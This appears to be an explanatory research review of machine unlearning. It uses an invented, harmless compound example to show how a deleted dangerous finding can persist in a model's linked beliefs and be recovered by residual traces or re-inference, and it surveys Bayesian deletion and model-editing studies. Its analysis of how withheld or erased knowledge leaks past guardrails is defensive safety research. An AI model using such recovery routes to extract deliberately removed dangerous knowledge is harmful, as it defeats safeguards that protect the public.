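# Spread of a Single Dangerous Finding Through the Linked Beliefs of a Learned World Model

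## What it means for a finding to spread through a learned model

Unlearning means altering a trained AI model so that it no longer holds a given piece of information, without retraining it from scratch. For a model that does science, the information might be a single experimental result that turns out to be dangerous. Learning a result usually also changes the model's predictions about related matters, and deleting the original entry leaves those changes in place. Someone, or the model itself, might then be able to infer the deleted result from them.

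In a harmless invented example, a laboratory runs an AI system that predicts how chemicals behave. The laboratory finds that compound K breaks down in sunlight and adds the result to the system's data. After the next round of training, the system gives a high probability to the statement "K breaks down in sunlight". It also gives a higher probability than before to the same statement about five untested compounds that share a chemical group with K. The laboratory then decides to remove the result about K from the system. An engineer deletes the entry and adjusts the model until it stops giving the answer. A week later, a chemist asks the system about the five related compounds, gets a high probability for each, and asks what these probabilities suggest about K.

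The system in this story contains a world model, the part that represents how the world works and assigns probabilities to statements about it. A "belief" here is just one of those probabilities. The prior is the set of probabilities before the evidence comes in, and the posterior is the set after it. The sunlight result is the finding, and its entry in the data is the record. The five statements about the relatives are linked beliefs because their probabilities change when the finding arrives.

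In most current systems, nobody can read the world model like a table, because it is stored in the weights of a neural network. These are the numbers that set how strongly the network's units affect one another. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce its errors. Training on the result about K can therefore make small changes to many weights that also serve other predictions, instead of storing the result in one place. Deleting the record afterwards does not undo those changes.

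### The Scientist AI proposal

In most AI models, the spread of a finding is a by-product of training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative to AI agents called the Scientist AI, which is designed solely to spread evidence correctly. It would estimate how probable statements are given the evidence, and would pursue no goals.

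Their version has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories about causes and effects and weights each one by its likelihood times its prior. The likelihood is how probable the theory makes the observed data. The prior shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so short theories start with an advantage. The inference machine is meant to answer questions with the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. There are far too many theories to collect every prediction, so a neural network learns to give the average directly, a technique called amortised inference.

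Suppose that on one theory, the chemical group compound K shares with its five relatives absorbs light and splits the molecule, and that on a rival theory the group is harmless. The sunlight result moves weight from the rival theory to the first. The relatives' probabilities then rise too, because each is an average over the same theories.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the design more precisely. Training targets the posterior Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ), where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a dataset of n observations. A network called the Predictor takes a question and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that statement y is true given x. The training objective measures error and reaches zero only when Q equals Pₙ on every question. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might be relevant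 to a question, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to those as well.

Before any of this, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation sorts every record in the raw data as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records only that a source made a claim. The laboratory's own measurement of K would be a factual observation, while a review article's report that K breaks down in sunlight would be a communication act. The truth of that report would be a hidden variable whose probability the Predictor has to estimate. So far contextualisation exists only as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm.

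The 2026 paper has an example close to compound K. Bengio and colleagues argue that a single fact of the form "compound C has property P" can explain reports in many different places, and that fixing one such fact "propagates consistency pressure across the entire dataset". They give this as a reason to expect the system to settle on explanations that are facts about the world rather than facts about who said what. This spreading is useful in a scientific instrument, but it might also make a fact hard to remove once the system has learned it.

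Nobody can yet try the experiment on a Scientist AI. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build the system, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that the immediate aim was a guardrail for existing commercial models and that the eventual product was still undecided. An undated overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, *The Scientist AI*, describes the work as under way, with each component being tested at increasing scale. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components. The experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page tests whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. Bengio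 and colleagues noted in 2025 that the methods behind the world model that weighs theories had handled only specialised theories with short descriptions, and had not yet been shown to scale up.

Neither the 2025 paper nor the 2026 paper has a section on removing a result that the system has learned. The 2026 design allows observations made after deployment to be added to the dataset for a later training run. It guards against dangerous knowledge when an answer is about to be released. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example in which a user asks whether a certain procedure will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance. The Predictor, now used as a guardrail, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to a harm on the designers' list, and the system returns no prediction. The user learns nothing from that answer,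 but the 55% estimate remains in the Predictor. Withholding the answer about K also wouldn't be enough if the system still answered freely about K's five relatives.

### Where the finding leaves a mark

An engineer who wants to remove K will probably start with the record, which is the easiest trace to erase, although there may be more copies than expected. Under the 2026 design, whenever a source asserts a claim, the Explainer must include "the claim is true" among its candidate explanations. So if three articles mention the sunlight result, training keeps using the statement "K breaks down in sunlight" even after the laboratory's own measurement is deleted.

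The weights may also hold information about K itself, namely that it breaks down and perhaps how fast. In this design, the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so anything it retains about K has to be in its weights. Its answers do not fully reveal what the weights hold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that their accuracy argument does not rule out deductions that occur in the network's hidden layers and never appear in its answers.

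Linked beliefs are also stored in the weights, but they are about something other than K. An engineer could remove every trace of K's own measurement and leave the five raised probabilities unchanged, because they contain no reference to K and a search for it would miss them.

A finding can also change how the model gets from evidence to conclusions. After the sunlight result, the network may give more weight to the shared chemical group in any question about light, even for compounds that otherwise look nothing like K. In the 2025 design this can happen directly, because the inference machine can train on synthetic data that the world model generates. If the finding raised the weight of the light-splitting theory, more of the molecules in those simulated examples will break down, and the inference machine will learn from all of the examples, even if none includes K. Deleting K's record does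 not remove the simulated examples or change what the inference machine learned from them.

The last place the finding spreads is outside the network. The laboratory sees the result, forms a hypothesis about the whole family, and orders sunlight tests on three of the relatives, leaving notes and logs along the way. The new measurements are good evidence about those three compounds, and they would not exist without the result for K. In the formal setup of the 2026 paper, which statement somebody checked is itself a variable, so a sudden run of sunlight tests on K's relatives is evidence that something prompted them.

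### What clean deletion would be

Forgetting that K breaks down is different from believing that K is stable. An engineer who sets the probability of breakdown to zero has replaced a true result with a false one, and a single stable compound among six similar ones would look odd enough to invite suspicion. The sensible target is the probability the model would have given if it had never been trained on the result, which might be quite high for an ordinary organic compound.

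That target is the retrained reference, a model trained from the start by the same method and on the same data, but with the finding left out. Deletion is clean when the altered model matches the retrained reference on questions about K, its relatives and everything else, and when no more about K can be recovered from its weights than from the reference's. An altered model fails this standard if it keeps too much about K or loses chemistry that the reference still has.

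For an ideal Scientist AI, the reference would be the posterior on the reduced dataset, which is unique. Real training runs produce different models because each run starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. A fair comparison therefore needs several references, and the altered model passes if it falls within the normal variation among them. Training these references takes a lot of compute, and unlearning is meant to avoid full retraining, so the standard is easiest to apply to small models.

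The laboratory also has to decide how much to leave out. If it drops only K's own record, the reference still trains on the three sunlight tests that K's result prompted, and may well give K a high probability because of them. An altered model that does the same would pass. If the laboratory drops the three tests as well, the reference loses true measurements of other compounds. An operator who mostly wants to keep a useful model could reasonably drop only K's record. But dropping the tests too is the right choice for finding out how a deleted result comes back, since they were run only because of K's result and so are not independent of it.

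### Three explanations of recovery

After the engineer has finished, the chemist's questions may still lead the model to answer that K probably breaks down in sunlight. One possible explanation is a residual trace, meaning that the deletion hid the information without removing it. For example, the model may have learned to decline questions about K while its weights still encoded the measurement. In that case, the laboratory needs a better method of deletion.

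Alternatively, the information about K is gone, but the beliefs it changed about the five relatives remain changed, and the model (or the chemist) works back from them to K, which is called re-inference. A better eraser aimed at K will not prevent this. The laboratory would also have to reset the beliefs about the relatives, and would lose some correct predictions about them.

The model may also have reached its answer without the finding. Perhaps K absorbs ultraviolet light strongly, and the textbooks in the training data explain what tends to follow. A model that never saw the sunlight result would then give the same answer, which makes this independent rediscovery. Deleting the finding cannot prevent it. Keeping the answer out of reach would require removing ordinary chemistry or controlling what the system releases.

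The chemist sees the same sentence on the screen in all three cases, so telling them apart takes further tests.

| Test | Residual trace | Re-inference | Independent rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the same questions to retrained references | The references do not recover the finding | The references do not recover the finding | The references recover it about as often |
| Reset the linked beliefs to the references' values | Recovery continues | Recovery stops | Recovery continues |
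| Ask for a detail that only the record held, such as the exact time in which half of K broke down | The detail may come back | The detail does not come back | The detail does not come back |

In practice the explanations will often be mixed. If the references sometimes recover the finding and the altered model does so more often, independent rediscovery explains recovery at the references' rate, and only the excess requires a trace or re-inference. When the altered model is asked for a detail, a correct half-life to the minute is strong evidence of a trace, but a failure shows little because a trace may be too coarse to hold the number. Resetting the linked beliefs is the hardest of these tests to carry out cleanly, because the weights behind their probabilities may also hold what is left of K, and changing them could destroy both.

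Habits of inference make the diagnosis even harder. If training on the finding made the network rely more on the shared chemical group, it may still infer the finding about K from public evidence that would be inconclusive for a reference. Resetting the five relatives would not prevent this, and the network would not reproduce any distinctive detail of the finding, so the habit would look like a coarse residual trace. Testing compounds far from K could distinguish the two, because a habit should make the altered model differ from the references wherever the chemical group appears, while a trace of K's own measurement should do so only for K.

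## What probability theory says about adding and removing one result

An example with invented numbers for compound K shows how much of a deleted result can remain in the linked beliefs and what exact deletion requires.

Let H be the hypothesis that K and its five relatives share a weak bond that sunlight can break. Before anyone tests K, the model gives H a probability of 0.1. K will break down in the test with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false. The likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.1 = 9, measures how strongly a breakdown favours H.

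Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds, meaning the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after a result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds on H start at 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. When K breaks down, the likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds become 1/9 × 9 = 1 and the probability of H rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

Each relative would break down with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. Before the test, the model's probability that any given relative would break down is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. After the test, it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The probability nearly doubles for all five relatives, although none of them has been tested.

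### Reading the result back

Suppose the engineer deletes the record and makes the model treat K as untested, but leaves the probabilities of H and the relatives unchanged. A chemist who knows how the model works wants to find out what happened to K. The model gives each relative a probability of 0.5. If p is the current probability of H, then 0.2 + 0.6p = 0.5, so p is 0.5 and the odds are 1. The chemist knows the odds started at 1/9, so something has multiplied them by 9, as a breakdown of K would.

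If K had been stable, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and the probabilities for its relatives would have dropped to about 0.21 instead. So if the test of K is the only experiment that could have changed these beliefs, the chemist can infer its result with certainty from the probabilities.

| State of the model | Probability of H | Each relative | Probability that K breaks down |
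|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| After K breaks down | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Record deleted, linked beliefs left | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| If K had been stable | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0 |

The model's answer about K is much less certain than the chemist's. With the record gone and H still at 0.5, the model assigns K a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, whereas a retrained reference would assign 0.18. A user who asks about K therefore gets a raised probability, and only someone who can compare the model with its starting point can recover the result itself.

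To make that comparison, the chemist needs the figures 0.8 and 0.2, the starting probability of H, and a list of the experiments that might have changed it. The first two figures are easy to get if the model answers conditional questions, such as how likely a relative is to break down if H is true. The starting probability is harder to get because the altered model no longer holds it, but an older copy of the model or a retrained reference would supply it. One relative is enough when the probabilities are exact. The other four help when the answers are noisy, because averaging five answers with independent errors more than halves the typical error.

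### Dividing the result out

Since learning the result multiplied the odds by 9, removing it means dividing them by 9. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, write the general rule as

p(θ | Dᵣ) ∝ p(θ | D) / p(Dₑ | θ).

θ stands for whatever is unknown, D for all the data, Dₑ for the erased data and Dᵣ for the data that remain. The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, θ is whether H is true. Dividing 0.5 by 0.9 gives 0.556 for H, dividing 0.5 by 0.1 gives 5 for its opposite, and rescaling the pair gives 0.1 and 0.9. The model then recalculates the probabilities of the relatives from H, and they return to 0.26.

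Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026) derived this rule in *Coherent Information Deletion* by comparing the information that goes into a deletion with the information that comes out. They looked for the new distribution that neither loses nor adds information. The difference between input and output is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. Only the posterior based on the remaining data alone makes it zero, so an ideal reasoner would get the same answer by dividing the result out as by retraining without it.

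An engineer could have got back to 0.1 more simply by restoring a copy of the model saved before the test. This stops working once other results have come in. Suppose the laboratory has also tested one of the relatives, as it would have done anyway, and that compound broke down too. This second result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Suppose also that the two results are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether H is true, neither result changes the probability of the other. The ratios then multiply, so the odds on H become 1/9 × 9 × 4 = 4, and its probability is 0.8.

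Dividing by 9 leaves odds of 4/9, a probability of about 0.31. A model that had seen only the second result would have odds of 1/9 × 4, which is also 4/9, so the division is right. The four untested relatives should now be at 0.38. Resetting them to 0.26 would discard the valid second result along with K's.

### Where division goes wrong

Now suppose the two tests used the same lamp, and a lamp that is too strong can split even a sound molecule. The two breakdowns then tend to occur together if H is false. Let the probability of both in that case be 0.08, rather than the 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 that independence would give. If H is true, let it stay at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The likelihood ratio for the pair of results falls from 36 to 0.72/0.08 = 9, and the probability of H is 0.5.

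An engineer who divides the current odds of 1 by K's own ratio of 9 gets 1/9, the model's odds before either test. This removes the effect of the second result as well. The right answer is still 4/9, because the second result on its own still has a ratio of 4. To get 4/9, the engineer has to use the probability that K broke down given that the relative had also broken down. That probability is 0.72/0.8 = 0.9 if H is true and 0.08/0.2 = 0.4 if it is false. The ratio is therefore 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and dividing the current odds by it gives 1/2.25 = 4/9.

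Montcho and colleagues use this conditional divisor in their general rule, which reduces to plain division when the results are conditionally independent. The conditional version requires knowing the remaining data and how they relate to K's. If someone thinks of the lamp, the engineer could instead add its strength to the model as a second unknown. The two results might then be independent given both unknowns, and plain division would work again.

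The division also has to use the same weight that the result had in training. Montcho and colleagues showed this when they extended their rule to systems that learn through a loss function, where a weight sets how much the data count against the prior. Suppose training had given K's result only half its proper weight, so that it multiplied the odds by 3 (the square root of 9) and brought them to 1/3. Dividing by the full 9 would lower the odds to 1/27 and each relative's probability to 0.22. That is close to the 0.21 that would have followed from a stable K, so the chemist might conclude that K had passed the test.

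With two hypotheses, a badly judged division only gives a wrong number. A neural network has a posterior over every possible setting of its weights, which is too complicated to compute, so people fit a simpler distribution to it, often a bell curve. Variational inference, a common way to do this, searches a family of simple distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true posterior. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these fits are often too narrow and are least accurate in the tails, at settings of the weights with very low probability. Division can also magnify errors most in the tails, because a setting that made the erased data very improbable has a tiny divisor.

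They demonstrated the damage on a cubic curve fitted to synthetic points, from which they erased a cluster of informative ones. Before any deletion, the fitted posterior had a KL divergence of 0.117 from the retrained one. Aiming directly for the divided distribution raised the divergence to 266.68, more than two thousand times as high, a failure they call catastrophic unlearning. One remedy was to switch off the division wherever the fitted probability fell below a chosen fraction of its peak, which lowered the divergence to 0.0899 at the better of two settings. Reversing the direction in which the method measured divergence worked better, lowering it to 0.0158. When they erased 100,000 of about two million airline flight records, the reversed method, which is still an approximation to deletion, cut the divergence from 4,344 to 455.

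Rawat, Requeima and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning*, tried two approximate unlearning methods on a small neural network that had learned a sine curve from 300 points. They deleted the 200 points in the middle and kept a cluster of 50 on each side. Both methods were highly sensitive to a tuning setting that balances forgetting against staying close to the old posterior. In one variational run, the predictions missed one of the clusters the network was supposed to remember.

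Rawat and colleagues also give a small example in which division fails. A single unknown θ has an exact posterior proportional to exp(−θ⁴ − 0.5θ²) after two observations. A bell curve fitted at the peak keeps only exp(−0.5θ²). Removing one of the observations means dividing by exp(−(θ − 1)²), which adds θ² to the exponent, so the result grows like exp(0.5θ²) as θ moves away from zero. No rescaling can turn that into a probability distribution. Dividing the exact posterior by the same factor would still give a valid distribution, because the θ⁴ term, which the fit dropped, outweighs the rest.

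If K could break down only when H was true, the result would have raised the probability of H to 1, whatever the odds had been beforehand. A model that started at 1/9 and one that started at 4/9 would both end at 1, so an engineer who had only the finished model and K's record could not tell which odds to restore.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, proved that many ordinary learning methods face the same obstacle. In a chemical version of their simplest example, a learner stores only the weakest light that has broken down any compound in the family, and K has the lowest value, 10 units. The next lowest might be 12 units in one laboratory's data and 40 in another's. Both models store 10. After K is deleted, one model should store 12 and the other 40, but neither number appears in the model or in K's result. They showed that for the hard-margin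 support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, no useful deletion method that uses only the model and the deleted items can guarantee a result within a fixed distance of retraining on every dataset.

A learner can avoid this by memorising more than it needs for its predictions. For the threshold learner, Radić and colleagues calculated that ordinary training keeps about log(N/n) bits about a dataset of n points drawn from N possible values. A learner that allows up to m points to be deleted later must keep on the order of m times as much. A model built for clean deletion may therefore hold more information about its training data, which is a drawback if the concern is that someone will steal the weights.

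Some learning algorithms can forget data using only the data to be forgotten. *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2026) proves this for Gibbs algorithms, which pick a model at random and favour models with a low training error. Training a second Gibbs algorithm on only the unwanted data, with the first as its reference and the right scaling, gives exactly the distribution that retraining without that data would have given. Like dividing K's odds, this works because the full distribution keeps information that a single best answer loses. A large neural network is normally a single set of weights, so the engineer has no such distribution to start from.

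### Evidence in the input and evidence in the weights

In amortised inference, a network learns to produce posterior estimates directly. How hard it is to remove K's result depends on whether the network received the result as an input or as training data.

In the usual statistical version, the real data are an input to a trained network. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) describes software for training such networks on simulations. The scientist writes a simulator, generates many examples of unknown quantities together with the data they would produce, and trains a network to infer the quantities from the data. *Posterior SBC* (2025) distinguishes this training stage from an inference stage, in which the trained network takes any new dataset and returns an approximate posterior, typically in well under a second. A laboratory working this way would train on thousands of simulated chemical families, some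 with the weak bond and some without, and supply the real result for K only after training.

To withdraw the result, the laboratory runs the network again without it. If the simulations included cases in which nobody had tested K, the answers return to roughly 0.1 for H and 0.26 for each relative, and no weight has to change. This fails if the laboratory has already used K's result to adjust the simulator and retrained the network on the new examples.

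A language model that reads the result in its prompt can be treated in much the same way. However, *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) points out that the deleted item may have influenced which other examples went into the prompt, for instance if the selection method first sorted the whole dataset into clusters. Fully removing the item then requires selecting the examples again without it. If a search tool had picked five articles because they resembled K's result, it would have to search again without K.

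Once a model has trained on the result, deleting the result's row from the dataset doesn't change the model's weights, so the probabilities of related claims stay at 0.5. This would apply to a Scientist AI trained on the result, since Bengio and colleagues want most of the computation to happen during training so that the network can answer quickly afterwards.

The engineer also can't simply find K's contribution to the weights and subtract it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Machine Unlearning*, list the incremental nature of training as one of the field's basic difficulties, because each update affects what later examples contribute. Suppose the network trains on K's result and then on the breakdown of one relative. In a typical network, the adjustment grows with the error in the prediction. Having learned about K, the network gives the relative's breakdown a probability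 of 0.5, an error of 0.5. Without K, it would have given 0.26, an error of 0.74. The relative's measurement therefore changes the weights less because K came first, and subtracting K's update would not correct this.

### A criterion for removal

When there is no posterior to divide, engineers need some other definition of removal. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose

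I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Here θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure and Y is the answer to the question that the model should forget. I is mutual information, the average amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When the mutual information between the altered weights and Y is zero, someone who has those weights can guess Y no better than someone without them. The paper's example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

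K's starting probability of 0.18 amounts to 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the test result. If the engineer deletes only the record, the probability for K's relatives remains 0.5 if K broke down and 0.21 if it was stable. The weights therefore reveal K's result, and the mutual information between the weights and the result is the full 0.68 bits. Exact division reduces it to zero, provided that K's result is the only evidence the model has.

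Deeb and Roger restrict the criterion to answers that are practically impossible to guess, and they want test facts that the rest of the training data does not help to predict. Scientific findings seldom meet these conditions. Suppose the data also include a test of one relative. A model that has never seen K's result should give K a probability of 0.35 if that relative broke down and 0.12 if it was stable. Across the two cases, its weights carry about 0.04 bits of information about K, so the model fails the criterion even though there is nothing in it to remove. Reducing that information to zero would require deleting the relative's result too, or making the model wrong about chemistry.

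The criterion therefore has to take the remaining evidence, R, as given:

I(U(θ); Y | R) = 0.

The test is whether the altered weights would reveal anything about K to someone who already had all the remaining data, R. A retrained reference model passes because its weights depend only on R and the randomness of training.

Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, explain that the problem is easy to miss because the standard definition treats deleted data as protected if the model matches a retrained one. This makes sense only if the remaining data contain little information about the deleted data. Other researchers have made this condition explicit. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) targets the marginal effect of the deleted data, meaning the shifts in a model's output that the remaining data do not explain. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*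 (2026), which covers models trained across many participants, argues that information shared by the deleted and remaining data should stay.

That argument suits privacy, where a person has no claim to remove what the model would have learned from other people's data anyway. It is less reassuring when the finding is dangerous. People can use the shared information to rediscover the finding independently, so a model can meet the conditional criterion perfectly and still help someone work out K.

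In one respect the conditional criterion is harder to meet. A chemist who finds that the model gives H even odds may not know whether K's result or some combination of others produced those odds. A chemist who also has R can account for all the other results and see what remains. Lu and colleagues think it is often unrealistic to assume an attacker has all of the remaining data, and they propose a weaker standard that considers only what the system itself stores. But much of a chemistry model's remaining data may be in published journals, so it seems safer to assume that the attacker has read them.

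Neither version of the criterion requires the model to be useful. A model with blank weights would satisfy both, because nothing about K can be inferred from those weights. Radić and colleagues address the same loophole in their own definition by also requiring that a request to delete nothing leave the model almost unchanged.

### When little spreads

A linked belief moves by the change in the probability of H multiplied by the gap between the belief's probability if H is true and its probability if H is false. For each relative, this is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24. If the link had been weak, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the belief would have moved by only 0.04. Retrained references might easily differ from one another by that much, which would hide the shift in any single belief. Averaging over a hundred such beliefs would make the shift visible again, as long as their errors were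 independent.

Spread is also small when plenty of other evidence points the same way. If earlier work had already put the odds on H at 99 to 1, K's result would raise H's probability from 0.99 to 0.999, and each relative would gain about half a percentage point. The chemist could recover almost nothing about K's result from such small gains, but would hardly need to, because a model that had never seen the result would already give K a probability of 0.89.

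Nguyen and colleagues expect most practical deletions to be like this, since the erased data are usually few and real datasets are redundant. When they erased 412 randomly chosen banknotes from a set of 1,372, the original model's predictions were already within a KL divergence of about 0.001 of the retrained model's. In a synthetic problem with two classes of points, erasing 20 random points also made little difference, but erasing all 50 points of one class made a large difference. Neither of their methods worked well in that case, and the better one remained usable only by staying close to the model it was supposed to change. A dangerous finding is probably more like the missing class than the random banknotes, because there is little to gain from deleting a result that the rest of the data already implies.

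Rival explanations can hide a finding even when the shift is large. Suppose that ten other experiments could each have multiplied the odds on H by 9, and that the chemist thinks all eleven are equally likely to be the source. When the chemist sees the relatives at 0.5, there is a 1/11 chance that K broke down in a test and a 10/11 chance that K is untested, in which case its probability of breaking down is 0.5. The overall probability that K breaks down is therefore about 0.55. If K's test were the only possible source, the chemist would be certain. But the rival explanations hide only which experiment was responsible. The probability of the weak bond is still 0.5 instead of 0.1, and if the weak bond is the dangerous part, it hardly matters which compound revealed it.

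## Model-editing experiments: how far one changed fact reaches

An ideal reasoner who learns that K breaks down in sunlight raises the probability that each of its relatives does too from 0.26 to 0.5. A neural network may not make that adjustment. Researchers can test this with model editing, in which they change a single fact in a trained model and then ask the model about other facts.

Most of this work treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In "Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain", Messi is the subject, "plays for" is the relation and the club is the object. An edit replaces the object, for example with Inter Miami, and is meant to leave unrelated facts unchanged.

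### How an edit changes one association

Locate-and-edit methods find the part of the network that matters most for a fact and rewrite only that part. A standard example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and others introduced in 2022. It begins by measuring how much each internal state of the network contributes to the answer. The decisive state usually occurs at the last word, or piece of a word, in the subject's name, according to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*

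ROME then treats one layer of the network as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k* is the vector that represents the subject inside the network. The value is the output vector that would make the model give the new answer. ROME stores the new pair by changing the layer's weights from W to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

C summarises the keys already in use, and Λ is a vector proportional to the gap between the layer's current output and the desired one. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the scalar (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. The edit therefore shifts the layer's output along the same line for every input, and only the size and sign of the shift depend on the key.

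Other facts about the same subject have similar keys, so the edit strongly affects them too. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, measured this effect in small models they had trained on synthetic facts about 200 entities. After a ROME edit, the models still gave the right answer for over 99% of the facts that shared the edited fact's relation. For facts that shared its subject, the figure was between 17% and 57%, depending on the model.

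This is almost the opposite of how the finding should spread, given K's chemistry. The statements about K's five relatives share a relation with the finding ("breaks down in sunlight") but have different subjects. A ROME edit might corrupt the model's information about K's melting point and leave the statements about the relatives at 0.26. However, the synthetic facts were random, so training gave those models no basis for linking one entity with another. In a model trained on real chemistry, the keys for K and its relatives might be much closer together.

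### The RippleEdits benchmark

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether editing one fact in a model also changes the right related facts. In the paper's example, an edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark, RippleEdits, has three groups of edits. The first adds 2,000 facts that were new to the Wikidata database, the second replaces the objects of 1,000 randomly chosen facts with false ones, and the third does the same to 1,000 facts about popular subjects. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 questions, divided among six tests.

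| Test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is Nicholas's sibling |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's profession |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson also has Nicholas as a sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
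| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

Four of the six tests check that the change spreads, and the other two, preservation and relation specificity, check that it doesn't alter facts it shouldn't affect. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, using only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

The experiments edited the weights of four models that are now old, ranging from GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, to GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. The editing methods were ROME, MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes. Average accuracy over the six tests was between 38% and 66%. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. Logical generalisation was much less reliable. On GPT-J, accuracy with ROME was 53.8% for random subjects and only 5.5% for popular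 ones, perhaps because popular subjects have more facts that depend on them.

Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. On average this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA-7B. The advantage depends on the model. In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that in-prompt editing scored 82.0% on Vicuna-7B, against 68.7% for ROME, but only 26.1% on GPT-J, against 48.4% for ROME. Adding worked examples of step-by-step reasoning to the prompt raised the in-prompt scores to 89.8% on Vicuna-7B and 47.5% on GPT-J. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) showed that a new fact in the prompt can also disrupt the model's plan for answering a multi-step question.

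A fact in the prompt does not change the weights, so a model may be good at working out its consequences without having stored them. For K, weak spread during training would therefore not rule out re-inference. A capable model could start from the few linked beliefs that did change and do the rest of the reasoning when asked.

Cohen and colleagues sampled 200 failed answers on RippleEdits for each of six combinations of model and editing method, and sorted them into three kinds. The model either gave its old answer ("no effect"), abstained with a word such as "unknown", or produced a wrong object or unrelated text ("noise"). Abstentions and noise together made up at least 68% of the failures in every combination. For ROME on LLaMA, 20.5% of failures were "no effect", 45% were abstentions and 34.5% were noise.

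A low score on RippleEdits is therefore weak evidence that an edit stayed local. If a model used to name Prince's mother and now answers "unknown", the edit has affected that belief but has not replaced it with a sensible one.

### Shared storage as well as logic

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a way to tell which related facts an edit would reach. Their measure, GradSim, compares the gradients of two facts. A fact's gradient lists, for every weight in the model, how fast the probability of the right answer would change if that weight changed slightly. With q₁ and a₁ as the question and answer for one fact, and q₂ and a₂ for the other,

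GradSim = cos(∇P(a₁ | q₁), ∇P(a₂ | q₂)).

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Suppose a network had only two weights. The gradient is (0.3, 0.4) for the probability of "K breaks down in sunlight", (0.4, 0.3) for the same statement about a related compound, and (0.4, −0.3) for a statement about the melting point of some salt. The cosine between the first two gradients is 0.24/0.25 = 0.96, and the cosine between the first and third is 0. If training adds (0.3, 0.4) to the weights, the probability of the statement about K rises by about 0.25, the probability for the related compound rises by about 0.24, and the probability for the salt hardly changes. This calculation uses no information about chemistry. The first two probabilities rise together because the two statements depend on the weights in nearly the same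 way.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 with ROME and MEMIT and compared GradSim with how well each change carried over to related facts. The correlation was as high as 0.85, though they note that this does not establish a cause. They found no significant correlation for preservation and relation specificity, where nothing was supposed to change.

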